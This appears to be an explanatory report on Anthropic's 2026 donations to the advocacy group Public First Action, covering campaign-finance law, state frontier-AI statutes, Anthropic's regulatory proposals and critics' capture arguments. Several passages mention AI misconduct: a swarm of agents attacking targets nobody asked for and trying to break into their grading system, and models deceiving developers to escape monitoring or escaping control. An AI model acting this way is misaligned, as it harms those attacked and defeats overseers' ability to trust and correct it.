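# Anthropic's $40 million donation to influence US AI legislation in 2026

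## The two donations and the rules that govern them

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a US advocacy group that campaigns for legal safeguards on AI. Anthropic develops the Claude models and competes with OpenAI and Google to build the most capable systems, so it would have to obey many of the rules that the group wants.

Anthropic (2026) announced the first $20 million on 12 February. At the end of June, a person familiar with the matter said the company had given nothing since, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million on 21 July, citing the growing power of models such as its own Claude Mythos. Most outlets reported the second donation on 22 July, and Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) gave that as the date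 of the company's statement, but the statement itself is dated 21 July.

Public First Action said on 30 June that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Anthropic's February gift was then about a quarter of the total, and its July gift raised the company's share to at most two fifths. These figures fit a description of Anthropic as the network's largest publicly named donor better than as its chief funder, which is how Citation Needed's *Public First*, a profile from a project on political influence, describes the company.

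### Who runs Public First Action

Former members of Congress Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, launched the group in late 2025. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, lists Stewart as chair of its AI team in *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team* (2025).

In their first announcement, the two former congressmen planned one super PAC for each party and hoped to raise $50 million to elect candidates who support AI safeguards, according to Slashdot's *Two Former US Congressmen Announce Fundraising for Candidates Supporting AI Regulation*, which relayed The Hill's report. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The congressmen also planned a nonprofit to advocate for AI policy. They wanted to counter industry-backed groups, above all Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours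 lighter regulation and gets its money from technology investors and executives.

The founders describe their aims broadly. Eth's *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* quotes Stewart on "meaningful oversight" of the technology and Carson on risks to "our children, jobs, national security, and humanity". Anthropic's February announcement is more specific about the policies that the group and its allies share. They want AI companies to be open about how they manage risks, and they want a robust federal framework. They oppose any federal override of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. They also support export controls on AI chips and rules aimed at the nearest dangers, which Anthropic identifies as AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks.

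Public First Action has ties to three super PACs. Carson leads the Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. The third, Public First, works with both parties.

### Why the recipient is not a political action committee

Anthropic's money did not go to any of those committees, although many reports say or imply that it did. For example, CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) introduces Public First Action as a nonprofit with several PACs, but also counts it as one of the two biggest AI political action committees and attributes a remark about Anthropic's gift to "a spokesman for the PAC".

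The mistake is easy to make because one of the super PACs has almost the same name as the nonprofit, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did give $1 million to a super PAC. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported his personal gift on 16 July, five days before the company's second donation. The *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, a database from Transformer, a publication on the politics of AI, lists the gift under Public First, along with $1 million from Public First Action.

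The legal difference is large. A super PAC exists to influence elections. It may take unlimited sums from individuals, unions and corporations, but not from foreign nationals or federal contractors, according to the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*, a guide from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that administers campaign finance law. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* traces the form to litigation around the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision of 2010 and gives two further rules: a super PAC may not hand money to candidates or parties, and it must report its donors to the FEC. (Reuters is therefore loose in writing that the committees linked to Public First Action have "donated to" candidates. Committees of this kind pay for their own advertising in a candidate's favour.)

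Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), a "social welfare" organisation exempt from income tax under that section of the tax code. According to *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2024), a report for Congress, such an organisation may lobby without limit as long as the lobbying furthers its exempt purpose, and lobbying may be its only activity. It may also campaign for or against candidates, provided that campaigning is not its primary activity. It does not qualify for the status if it mainly serves private interests.

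The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) decides case by case whether campaigning is "primary", weighing the money, the staff and volunteer time, and the purposes behind each activity rather than applying a fixed percentage. In 2013 it proposed clearer rules and received a record number of public comments, but it never finalized the rules, and Congress then barred it from spending money on new ones.

The law allows Public First Action to do some electoral work, and the group had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Anthropic says the group cannot use the company's donations to influence the election of any candidate, which is a stricter limit than the law sets.

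### Who must name their donors

A super PAC names its donors in public reports. A 501(c)(4) tells the IRS how much each substantial donor gave, but under rules from 2020 it only has to keep the donors' names on file in case the IRS asks for them. Chung adds that the group's public annual return must show its payments to political committees. The public can therefore trace money from the nonprofit to a super PAC, but not from the original donor to the nonprofit.

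Candidate advertising is an exception. A nonprofit that spends at least $250 a year on ads urging a candidate's election or defeat must identify the donors who gave $200 or more to further such ads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Donor Disclosure* (2018). The nonprofit can avoid identifying them by giving money to a super PAC, which then buys the ads and reports the nonprofit as its donor.

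Anthropic's $40 million fell outside all of these duties. It is public knowledge because Anthropic announced it.

### What counts as an issue advertisement

Much of what a 501(c)(4) buys is issue advertising: ads about a topic or bill that don't ask people to vote for or against a candidate. Election law and tax law distinguish issue ads from campaign ads differently, so the same ad can count as an issue ad under one and a campaign ad under the other.

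According to the FEC's *Making independent expenditures*, an ad is "express advocacy" only if it unmistakably urges the election or defeat of an identifiable candidate, regardless of what its makers intended. It can do this with explicit words, such as "Smith for Congress", or with a message that a reasonable person could not read any other way.

An electioneering communication falls between express advocacy and pure issue advertising. It is a television or radio ad that refers to a federal candidate, runs within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election, and can reach at least 50,000 people in the candidate's district or state. A group that spends more than $10,000 a year on such ads must report the spending, according to the FEC's *Making electioneering communications*. The FEC's *PUBLIC FIRST ACTION INC* entry lists the nonprofit as an electioneering communication filer, not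 a political committee.

The test in tax law is vaguer and turns on whether the ad shows a preference for or against a candidate. *Political Ads* (Lunder, 2012) describes the circumstances that the IRS considers, including how close the election is, whether the ad mentions voting, whether it approves or disapproves of a candidate's position, and whether a scheduled vote in the legislature explains its timing. An ad can count as campaigning without naming anyone. Lunder gives the example of a message that runs shortly before an election, argues for mass transit over highways, and tells viewers to use their power at the polls. Whether that is campaigning depends mainly on whether transit has become an issue between the candidates, which nobody could tell from the ad alone.

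Public First Action works close to this boundary. The Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* describes the nonprofit's project to support Republican lawmakers who have backed AI safeguards, which includes more than $7 million of advertising featuring four members of Congress. Under the IRS factors, an ad is more likely to count as issue advocacy if it presents a senator only as someone about to vote on a bill, and as campaign activity if it praises the senator's record in the weeks before an election.

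### The law on frontier models

The legislation concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The law usually identifies them by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives the threshold in California, New York and Illinois as more than 10^26 operations. California also counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and other material changes, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The heaviest duties in all three states fall on "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

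No general federal law governs such models. CNBC reported in July that Congress was unlikely to pass one in 2026. The Senate was still working on a framework in mid-September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to its leaders.

States were the first to legislate on frontier AI. California's SB 53 was the first state statute specifically targeting frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act was originally tougher, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The version she signed in March 2026 closely tracks California's law, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) shows. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment also reduced the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million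 for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois then went further than either state with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

| Law | Signed | In force | Main duties for large developers | Time to report a serious incident | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
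| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | File disclosures; publish and follow a safety framework | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

The frameworks must address catastrophic risk. Illinois defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. None of the duties in the table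 requires a developer to get a licence before releasing a model.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect created a national framework. Congress could undo it through preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. A federal law could instead set a minimum that states may exceed, as Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories asked the Senate to do. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise wants to override state laws, which he told CNBC is "going to be the foundation of anything we do". Carson is less opposed to preemption than his group's campaigning might suggest. He told CNBC it would be natural if Washington came up with a comprehensive federal approach. Much of his disagreement with Scalise is therefore over what Congress must enact before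 it displaces state laws.

### The positions and the facts they depend on

Anthropic argues that AI capabilities are advancing faster than government can respond, and that rules for the most powerful models would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. The strength of this case for new laws depends partly on how much Claude Mythos can actually affect software security.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some critics accuse the company of wanting regulation in order to hinder its competitors. Whether they are right depends on which developers the rules would cover and what compliance would cost them. Leading the Future and its allies want a single, lighter national framework, and to support their position they need evidence that state laws are slowing the industry down. Others think Anthropic asks for too little,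 which can be judged by comparing its proposals with the binding, government-written standards that safety advocates want.

The spending raises factual questions about whether a nonprofit with three super PACs can keep $40 million from being spent on elections, whether Anthropic's lobbying disclosures match its public positions, and whether any AI legislation has advanced in Congress since the first donation.

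## Anthropic's case for the spending

Anthropic gave its reasons in the two donation statements, and Amodei explained them further in essays published in June, September and November 2026. The argument starts with AI advancing much faster than legislation. AI models were simple chatbots in 2023, and by early 2026 they were agents that could finish complex tasks. Anthropic wrote in February that it had to redesign a hard test for software engineering applicants several times because each new model beat the latest version. Congress can take several years to act, Amodei writes in his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and in that time AI could go from "an amusing toy" to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which he thinks is likely within a year or two if current trends hold. A government that waited for the danger to become obvious would then start too late. Even after passing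 a law, governments need time to build the capacity to contain the risks, as Anthropic wrote in July.

Anthropic also argued that the public already wants rules, citing a poll in which 69% of Americans said the government was "not doing enough to regulate the use of AI". The poll is good evidence that people want more regulation in general, but weaker evidence that they support Anthropic's particular programme, since someone worried about jobs or about children using chatbots could give the same answer as someone worried about biological weapons. Anthropic also wrote that there were "no official guardrails in place". This was fair at the federal level but overstated overall, because California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, had been in force for six weeks.

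Anthropic says money is part of the reason Congress isn't writing the AI rules voters want. In February it saw few organised efforts to mobilise people who understood the stakes, while "vast resources" had gone to political groups on the other side. The obvious example is Leading the Future, a super PAC that Axios reported in July had massive amounts of cash available for the midterms. By then, Public First Action had also raised more than $80 million, so Anthropic's description fits February better than July.

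Competition is the best reason for a developer to get involved in politics rather than only being careful with its own models. Amodei (2026) warns in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers to faster rivals, whereas a law requires caution from every large developer. This argument holds even if Anthropic isn't unusually virtuous, because any company that wants to be careful has a selfish reason to want its rivals bound as well.

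In June, Amodei published an essay alongside two policy proposals, one on testing frontier models and one on job losses, and wrote that Anthropic intended to give them "substantial financial backing". Six weeks later, Anthropic gave the second $20 million to Public First Action. The group's co-founder, Brad Carson, was among the people Amodei thanked for commenting on drafts of the essay.

### The four priorities of February

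Anthropic tied the first donation to four policies: transparency, a federal framework, chip export controls and targeted rules on the most immediate dangers. Transparency meant that developers would disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents, much as SB 53 already required. Anthropic would accept federal preemption of state laws only in exchange for stronger safeguards, but it didn't say in February how strong they had to be.

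Anthropic wants export controls to keep the United States ahead of authoritarian rivals. Amodei credits the existing controls on chips and chip-making machines with a major part of the American lead over China. He expects AI to become the dominant source of military power, and he compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He also uses the controls to answer the common objection that safety rules would let China catch up while American companies slowed down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz endorses that answer in his mostly critical commentary *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), arguing that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

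The targeted rules would cover biological weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic mentioned elsewhere in the statement that powerful systems might act outside their users' control, but it did not include this among the dangers it wanted regulated first. By June, it had added loss of control to those priorities.

### Why transparency stopped being enough

Amodei says the early requests were modest because nobody knew enough to write better ones. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought AI might one day help someone make biological weapons, or might misbehave on its own with terrible results, but it didn't know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A detailed law written then could have forced companies to do useless work without addressing the real hazards.

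Amodei says the company had seen this happen with its own Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments. With a fixed list of requirements, he writes, the ones that matter very little could easily take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing from the list. A statute is much harder to rewrite than a company's voluntary policy, and he gives this as the reason for his mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks. Disclosure looked like a safer first step because it would produce the evidence for a more precise law later.

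In June he wrote that it was time for the later law. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic says found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. He now wanted regulation modelled on bodies like the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees aircraft safety. Frontier models would go through technical testing and auditing, and the government would block or reverse releases that fell short. Anthropic took the same new position when it justified the donation in its July statement, writing that "transparency alone is insufficient".

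This is a reasonable explanation for a change of mind, and the earlier strategy allowed for one. But the new position relies heavily on what one company found with its own model. Amodei also leaves room for a further change, writing that governments may need more aggressive measures than these if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

### The Advanced AI Framework

Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework alongside the June essay. OpenAI had already released a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June, the day after a White House executive order on advanced AI, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted the government to go further than the order and make testing mandatory. In July Anthropic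 called its framework "the strongest policy proposal from any frontier lab or policymaker to date". Some of the framework's details support that description better than others.

Anthropic (2026) wrote the framework mainly for the US federal government. Its duties would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Unlike Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk, this list includes automated research but omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

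Developers would have to produce five kinds of document:

| Document | When | Main content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | Standing document | How the company evaluates each danger and makes decisions about its models; which officer is accountable |
| Certification | Every year | Confirmation to a government agency that the company complied with its safety framework |
| Risk report | At least every six months | The risk that remains in each category after safeguards, including risk from models used only inside the company |
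| System card | On general release of a model that is materially more capable or has materially weaker safeguards | Test methods and results, capabilities, limitations and observed behaviour |
| Incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | Events such as the theft of a model, a loss of control that injures someone, or a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring |

California and New York already require some of this. The proposal would add regular risk reports and outside evaluators, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary page with the same title as the essay. The standard for the risk reports is demanding, since someone who reads only the public version should reach a similar view of the risk as someone who has all the developer's information. But the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, which matches California's, is much less demanding than the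 72 hours allowed in New York and Illinois.

Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would also have to engage at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models and question the company. It would publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer's assessment. The developer could keep confidential information out of the review but generally could not suppress criticism. Amodei's essay describes this as mandatory testing by a qualified third party, which is a little stronger than the framework's wording. Developers would still run their own tests, and the evaluator would examine the models and check the developers' conclusions.

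Anthropic admits that a mature evaluation industry does not exist yet, and that companies might shop around for a lenient evaluator. It suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases, and that pooled or public funding could keep evaluators from depending on any one developer. Neither idea is part of the basic requirement, which lets developers pick their own evaluators.

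Companies would have to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), computing systems and internal processes against both outsiders and their own staff. They would also have to stage attacks on their own defences and tell the agency what kinds of weakness they found. Anthropic also wants official channels for reporting distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

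The agency could seek civil penalties against a company that skipped a required evaluation, published no safety framework or failed to report an incident. The penalties would rise with repeated violations and the company's global revenue, though Anthropic proposes no figures. The law would also prohibit misleading statements about compliance and protect employees who report problems.

Anthropic is less definite about the power to block a model. It offers a range of options and says policymakers could start with a lighter approach. Under the option it describes in detail, an agency could act if the developer had not published the required documents, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also act if either the developer's or the evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency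 could then pursue fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

Anthropic also lists several possible restraints on the agency. For example, lawmakers could require it to go to court for every remedy, or forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. Under the second restraint, if the developer and the evaluator both missed a danger or played it down, the agency could not block the model unless it could show that the evaluation was deficient. Public safety would then depend on the quality of the evaluators, whose profession Anthropic describes as immature.

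The framework also covers preemption more fully than Anthropic did in February. Anthropic proposes that Congress displace state law only if the federal regime is at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework, and only for specific functions such as testing, evaluator licensing and closely related reporting. States would keep their authority over everything else, and a company that complied with the federal law could still face claims under state law. Because the condition measures federal law against Anthropic's own framework, Congress could meet it by copying the framework exactly and still replace New York's 72-hour deadline with a 15-day one.

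The framework's second half covers society's defences, where governments and other industries would do most of the work. For biology, Anthropic recommends that companies selling synthetic DNA screen their orders, and that governments watch for new pathogens and stockpile reusable respirators. For software, it wants the national cybersecurity agency to be able to handle 10 to 100 times the current number of vulnerability reports, each in under seven days. It concedes that the equivalent agenda for loss of control is much less developed. On 8 July Anthropic recorded the framework as fulfilling its goal of producing a roadmap for policymakers, and said it would set a new policy goal.

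### We Must Pace the Frontier

The framework deals mostly with whether a model is safe to deploy. In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei turned to how fast companies should make models more capable, and concluded that they must slow down. Reece's blog post *Pacing the frontier* (2026) welcomed the essay the same day.

Two developments had changed Amodei's mind. The first was the pace of AI progress, which he wrote had been drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that graded their performance. Amodei accepts that no one was hurt and that the economic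 damage was minimal, but he thinks a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers within 6 to 12 months. The incident is good evidence that agents can misbehave together in this way, but much weaker evidence about when they could do damage on that scale.

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make their models safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm it, but not that training should halt. He thinks the pause that some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had then. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have something to study. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something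 going seriously wrong.

His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and called on governments to require its competitors to do the same. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would also give outside evaluators this access.

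These embedded evaluators were the most concrete addition to the June proposals. Under the framework, an evaluator would mainly examine models and review the developer's report, while an embedded one could watch a model in training and talk to the staff. Amodei conceded the weakness of self-reporting: Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

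Anthropic soon began to carry out the commitment. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Stanciuc writes that Anthropic is paying Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. In October Anthropic started giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and will publish its risk assessments. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic defines independence partly as holding no equity in the company being evaluated and not depending on it financially. Accenture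 is large enough that it may well meet these two criteria, but Anthropic still chose it and is paying it.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks this arrangement will fail. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that the government requires those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Without government enforcement, he expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. His objection is strong against the voluntary version but weaker against the whole proposal, because Amodei also wants governments to make the evaluators compulsory.

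After a draft bill of Anthropic's leaked and safety advocates responded angrily, the company promised to revise it, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. At the end of November, Amodei went further again. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The government could block a training run inside a company as well as a public release, according to a summary in Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post on technology and investment. In February Anthropic had asked mainly for disclosure, but Amodei was now asking for an agency that could stop a model from being trained. He also hardened his position on preemption, writing that federal law should mainly set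 a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

### What Anthropic denies

Amodei writes that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules for its own benefit. In February the company denied that its policies were for its benefit as a developer, arguing that effective governance "means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It also denied trying to hold back smaller or less well-funded developers, and said that transparency rules, for example, should apply only to companies building the most powerful models. It did not repeat either denial in July.

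Anthropic's reason for the first denial doesn't support it. A rule can bring more scrutiny to Anthropic and still help the company if its competitors find the rule harder to meet. Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that he wants the government to mandate testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, allows that the call for pacing may be sincere, but adds that a slower pace would also help the leading labs strategically. One of the July requests was for action against distillation. Anthropic cited national security, but it also benefits commercially when others cannot copy the models it sells access to.

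The second denial is easier to test. Anthropic gave transparency as its example, which is probably the cheapest duty it has asked for. Since June it has also called for outside evaluators, extensive security programmes and a risk report every six months. Whether smaller developers would avoid these burdens depends on where the law sets its thresholds and on what the duties would cost a company that crosses them.

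## The case that the rules would favour Anthropic over smaller rivals

Critics have accused Anthropic since at least 2025 of asking for rules that it can afford to follow but smaller developers cannot. According to PYMNTS's summary, The Wall Street Journal's report on the July donation attributed the accusation to unnamed critics, not to any member of Congress. People who made it under their own names in September and October 2026 included David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, and several newspaper columnists. Sacks was responding to Amodei's September essay on pacing, not to the donations.

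Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a cabinet-level agency to police AI. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* on an effort to give AI companies more freedom to cooperate.

### How a company can gain from a rule that costs it money

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues) describes regulatory capture as an industry co-opting regulation so that it puts private welfare ahead of public welfare. On this definition, industry influence counts as capture only if the public loses. Capture requires officials as well as companies, which is why *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) pairs "industry interference" with "government complicity".

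The conservative commentator Erick Erickson gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026). The board decided who could run an airline in the United States, and it approved no new trunk carriers in 40 years.

A company can also benefit without a friendly regulator. In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a strategy called raising rivals' costs, in which a company accepts a cost because it will hurt competitors more. The Supreme Court had already considered an alleged case in 1965, in which small coal mine operators accused large ones of agreeing with the miners' union on wages that only the large, mechanised mines could pay.

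As an invented example, suppose a rule costs every AI developer $20 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of its revenue on compliance, while a rival with $500 million would spend 4%. If the rival then raises its prices or leaves the market, and the large company picks up $50 million of its sales at a 50% profit margin, the large company makes an extra $25 million in profit and comes out $5 million ahead after paying for compliance.

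This example depends on fixed costs, which are roughly the same for a company of any size. Erickson makes the same argument about audits, which he thinks a large company can easily afford and a startup cannot.

A delay in approving models can hurt newcomers even if the paperwork is cheap. An established developer can keep selling its current model while an agency examines the next one, but a startup waiting for approval of its first model has nothing to sell and still has to pay its staff and computing bills.

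An incumbent also gains if the law requires what the company already does. Anthropic had a voluntary safety policy, published long system cards and tested for dangerous capabilities before any state required it to. A law requiring similar documents would add little to Anthropic's costs, while a competitor with different methods would have to build a new compliance system, even if its methods were just as safe.

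Rules can also favour one way of distributing models over another. Anthropic runs Claude on servers it controls, whereas developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights and run the model. An agency can order Anthropic to restrict a model already in use, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Users can also strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, so an honest report on its remaining risk would have to assume that some of them will. The same rule would therefore be harder for an open-weight developer to meet. This gives Anthropic a commercial advantage, but there is also a real safety reason for treating the two kinds of model differently.

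### Sacks's changing complaint

In October 2025, while still in the White House, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said it was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. He was responding to a published talk in which Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, compared AI to "a real and mysterious creature". A few days later, Sacks added that Anthropic wanted to bring in "Woke AI" rules through Democratic states such as California.

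His target then was state law. The White House had supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Anthropic called the moratorium "too blunt" and, after it failed, endorsed California's SB 53, according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025). The libertarian magazine Reason had already objected to Anthropic's opposition. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* warned that if Amodei got his way, Anthropic would face less competition, at the expense of innovation, security and consumers.

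SB 53's heaviest duties fall only on large developers, so it is a poor example of a law that crushes startups. Amodei replied that Anthropic had not supported the bill until it exempted all but the biggest labs. The claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for state regulation is also doubtful, because California's legislature had passed the stricter SB 1047 a year earlier, when Anthropic had mixed views on that bill.

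By August 2026 Sacks was complaining about something closer to licensing. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) discusses his comparison with the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state office that issues Americans' driving licences and is known for slow queues. This complaint was closer to what Anthropic then wanted, because Amodei had called in June for an agency that could block releases. But the Advanced AI Framework doesn't clearly require a developer to wait for a licence. It provides for intervention if something is wrong.

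Within a week of Amodei's September essay, Sacks made a third complaint, telling the labs to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel". He also said that METR, the nonprofit Amodei had named as a suitable embedded evaluator, was not independent but "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

Erickson extends the point about METR. He expects the experts who advise any new AI agency to come from nonprofits funded by Anthropic investors such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. Anthropic's definition of independence doesn't address this, because it covers an evaluator's financial ties to the company but not those of its donors. Competitors would have good reason to be wary of giving such an evaluator desks in their offices and access to their unreleased models, though the framework would let them choose a different one.

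Erickson's other evidence is weaker. He describes how Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic for at most four months, resigned in September with a warning that the industry was "gambling with our lives". The first three accounts to spread his post belonged to people whose groups receive money through a fund that directs Tallinn's giving. This shows that people worried about AI know and fund one another, but not that Anthropic arranged for a former employee to attack it in public.

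404 Media said Sacks's accusation would be more compelling from someone else, because he and Elon Musk had found that working directly for the president was a better way to shape AI rules to suit their investments. If a financial interest were enough to discredit a position on AI regulation, it would discredit theirs too.

### Companies that write the rules themselves

The columnist Timothy Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that big business is "the father of the regulations". He thinks "capture" is the wrong word because it usually means that an industry has taken over a regulator the public set up. A week earlier, in *AI is hardly the first industry where the big guys demanded regulation*, he rejected the assumption that large companies always want the government to leave them alone.

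This version fits Anthropic's actions better than Sacks's does. The company published a detailed framework, gave $40 million to an advocacy group with similar aims, and circulated a draft bill to congressional offices. It does not appear to have captured the present regulators. PYMNTS notes that the government had already briefly shut down two of Anthropic's models over security concerns, and that the military had labelled the company a security risk, which led Anthropic to take legal action.

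But a company can write a bill and still fail to get the law it wants. Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the reaction to the leaked draft put Anthropic on the defensive. Carney's argument is most worrying where Anthropic knows much more than the people checking its work. Few congressional offices can judge whether requiring a risk report every six months is the right rule or just suits the company that proposed it.

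### The argument from Anthropic's finances

Other critics focus on Anthropic's finances. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) remarked that the regulation Amodei wanted was conveniently the kind Anthropic could afford. By autumn 2026, some critics had gone further, arguing that Anthropic needed the regulation for financial reasons.

In *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, a business column for the Washington Examiner, Tiana Lowe Doescher (2026) argues that unless Anthropic's revenue keeps accelerating, the company can't afford for AI to lose its "effective oligopoly". Frontier developers spend heavily on training before they sell anything, and they need high prices to recover the money. If cheaper models come close in quality, customers leave or demand discounts. A rule that blocks or delays those models would protect Anthropic's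 prices. Erickson estimates that Anthropic lost between $10 billion and $15 billion from 2021 through 2025, and says that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months.

Whitney Curry Wimbish and David Dayen, writing from the left, also suggest in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (2026) that the labs' real reason for wanting to slow down could be their high rate of spending rather than safety. A joint slowdown would help the labs by lowering their costs rather than raising their prices, since each could spend less on its next model without fear that the others would overtake it.

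These arguments describe a plausible motive, but the same financial pressure also gives Anthropic reasons not to want strict rules. A company that depends on accelerating revenue could lose a lot if an agency blocks its newest model. Public alarm about AI may not help it raise money either. According to Erickson, Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public in October, and CNBC had reported that the company would list a backlash against AI as a risk to investors. Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's own public offering "given everything happening with safety".

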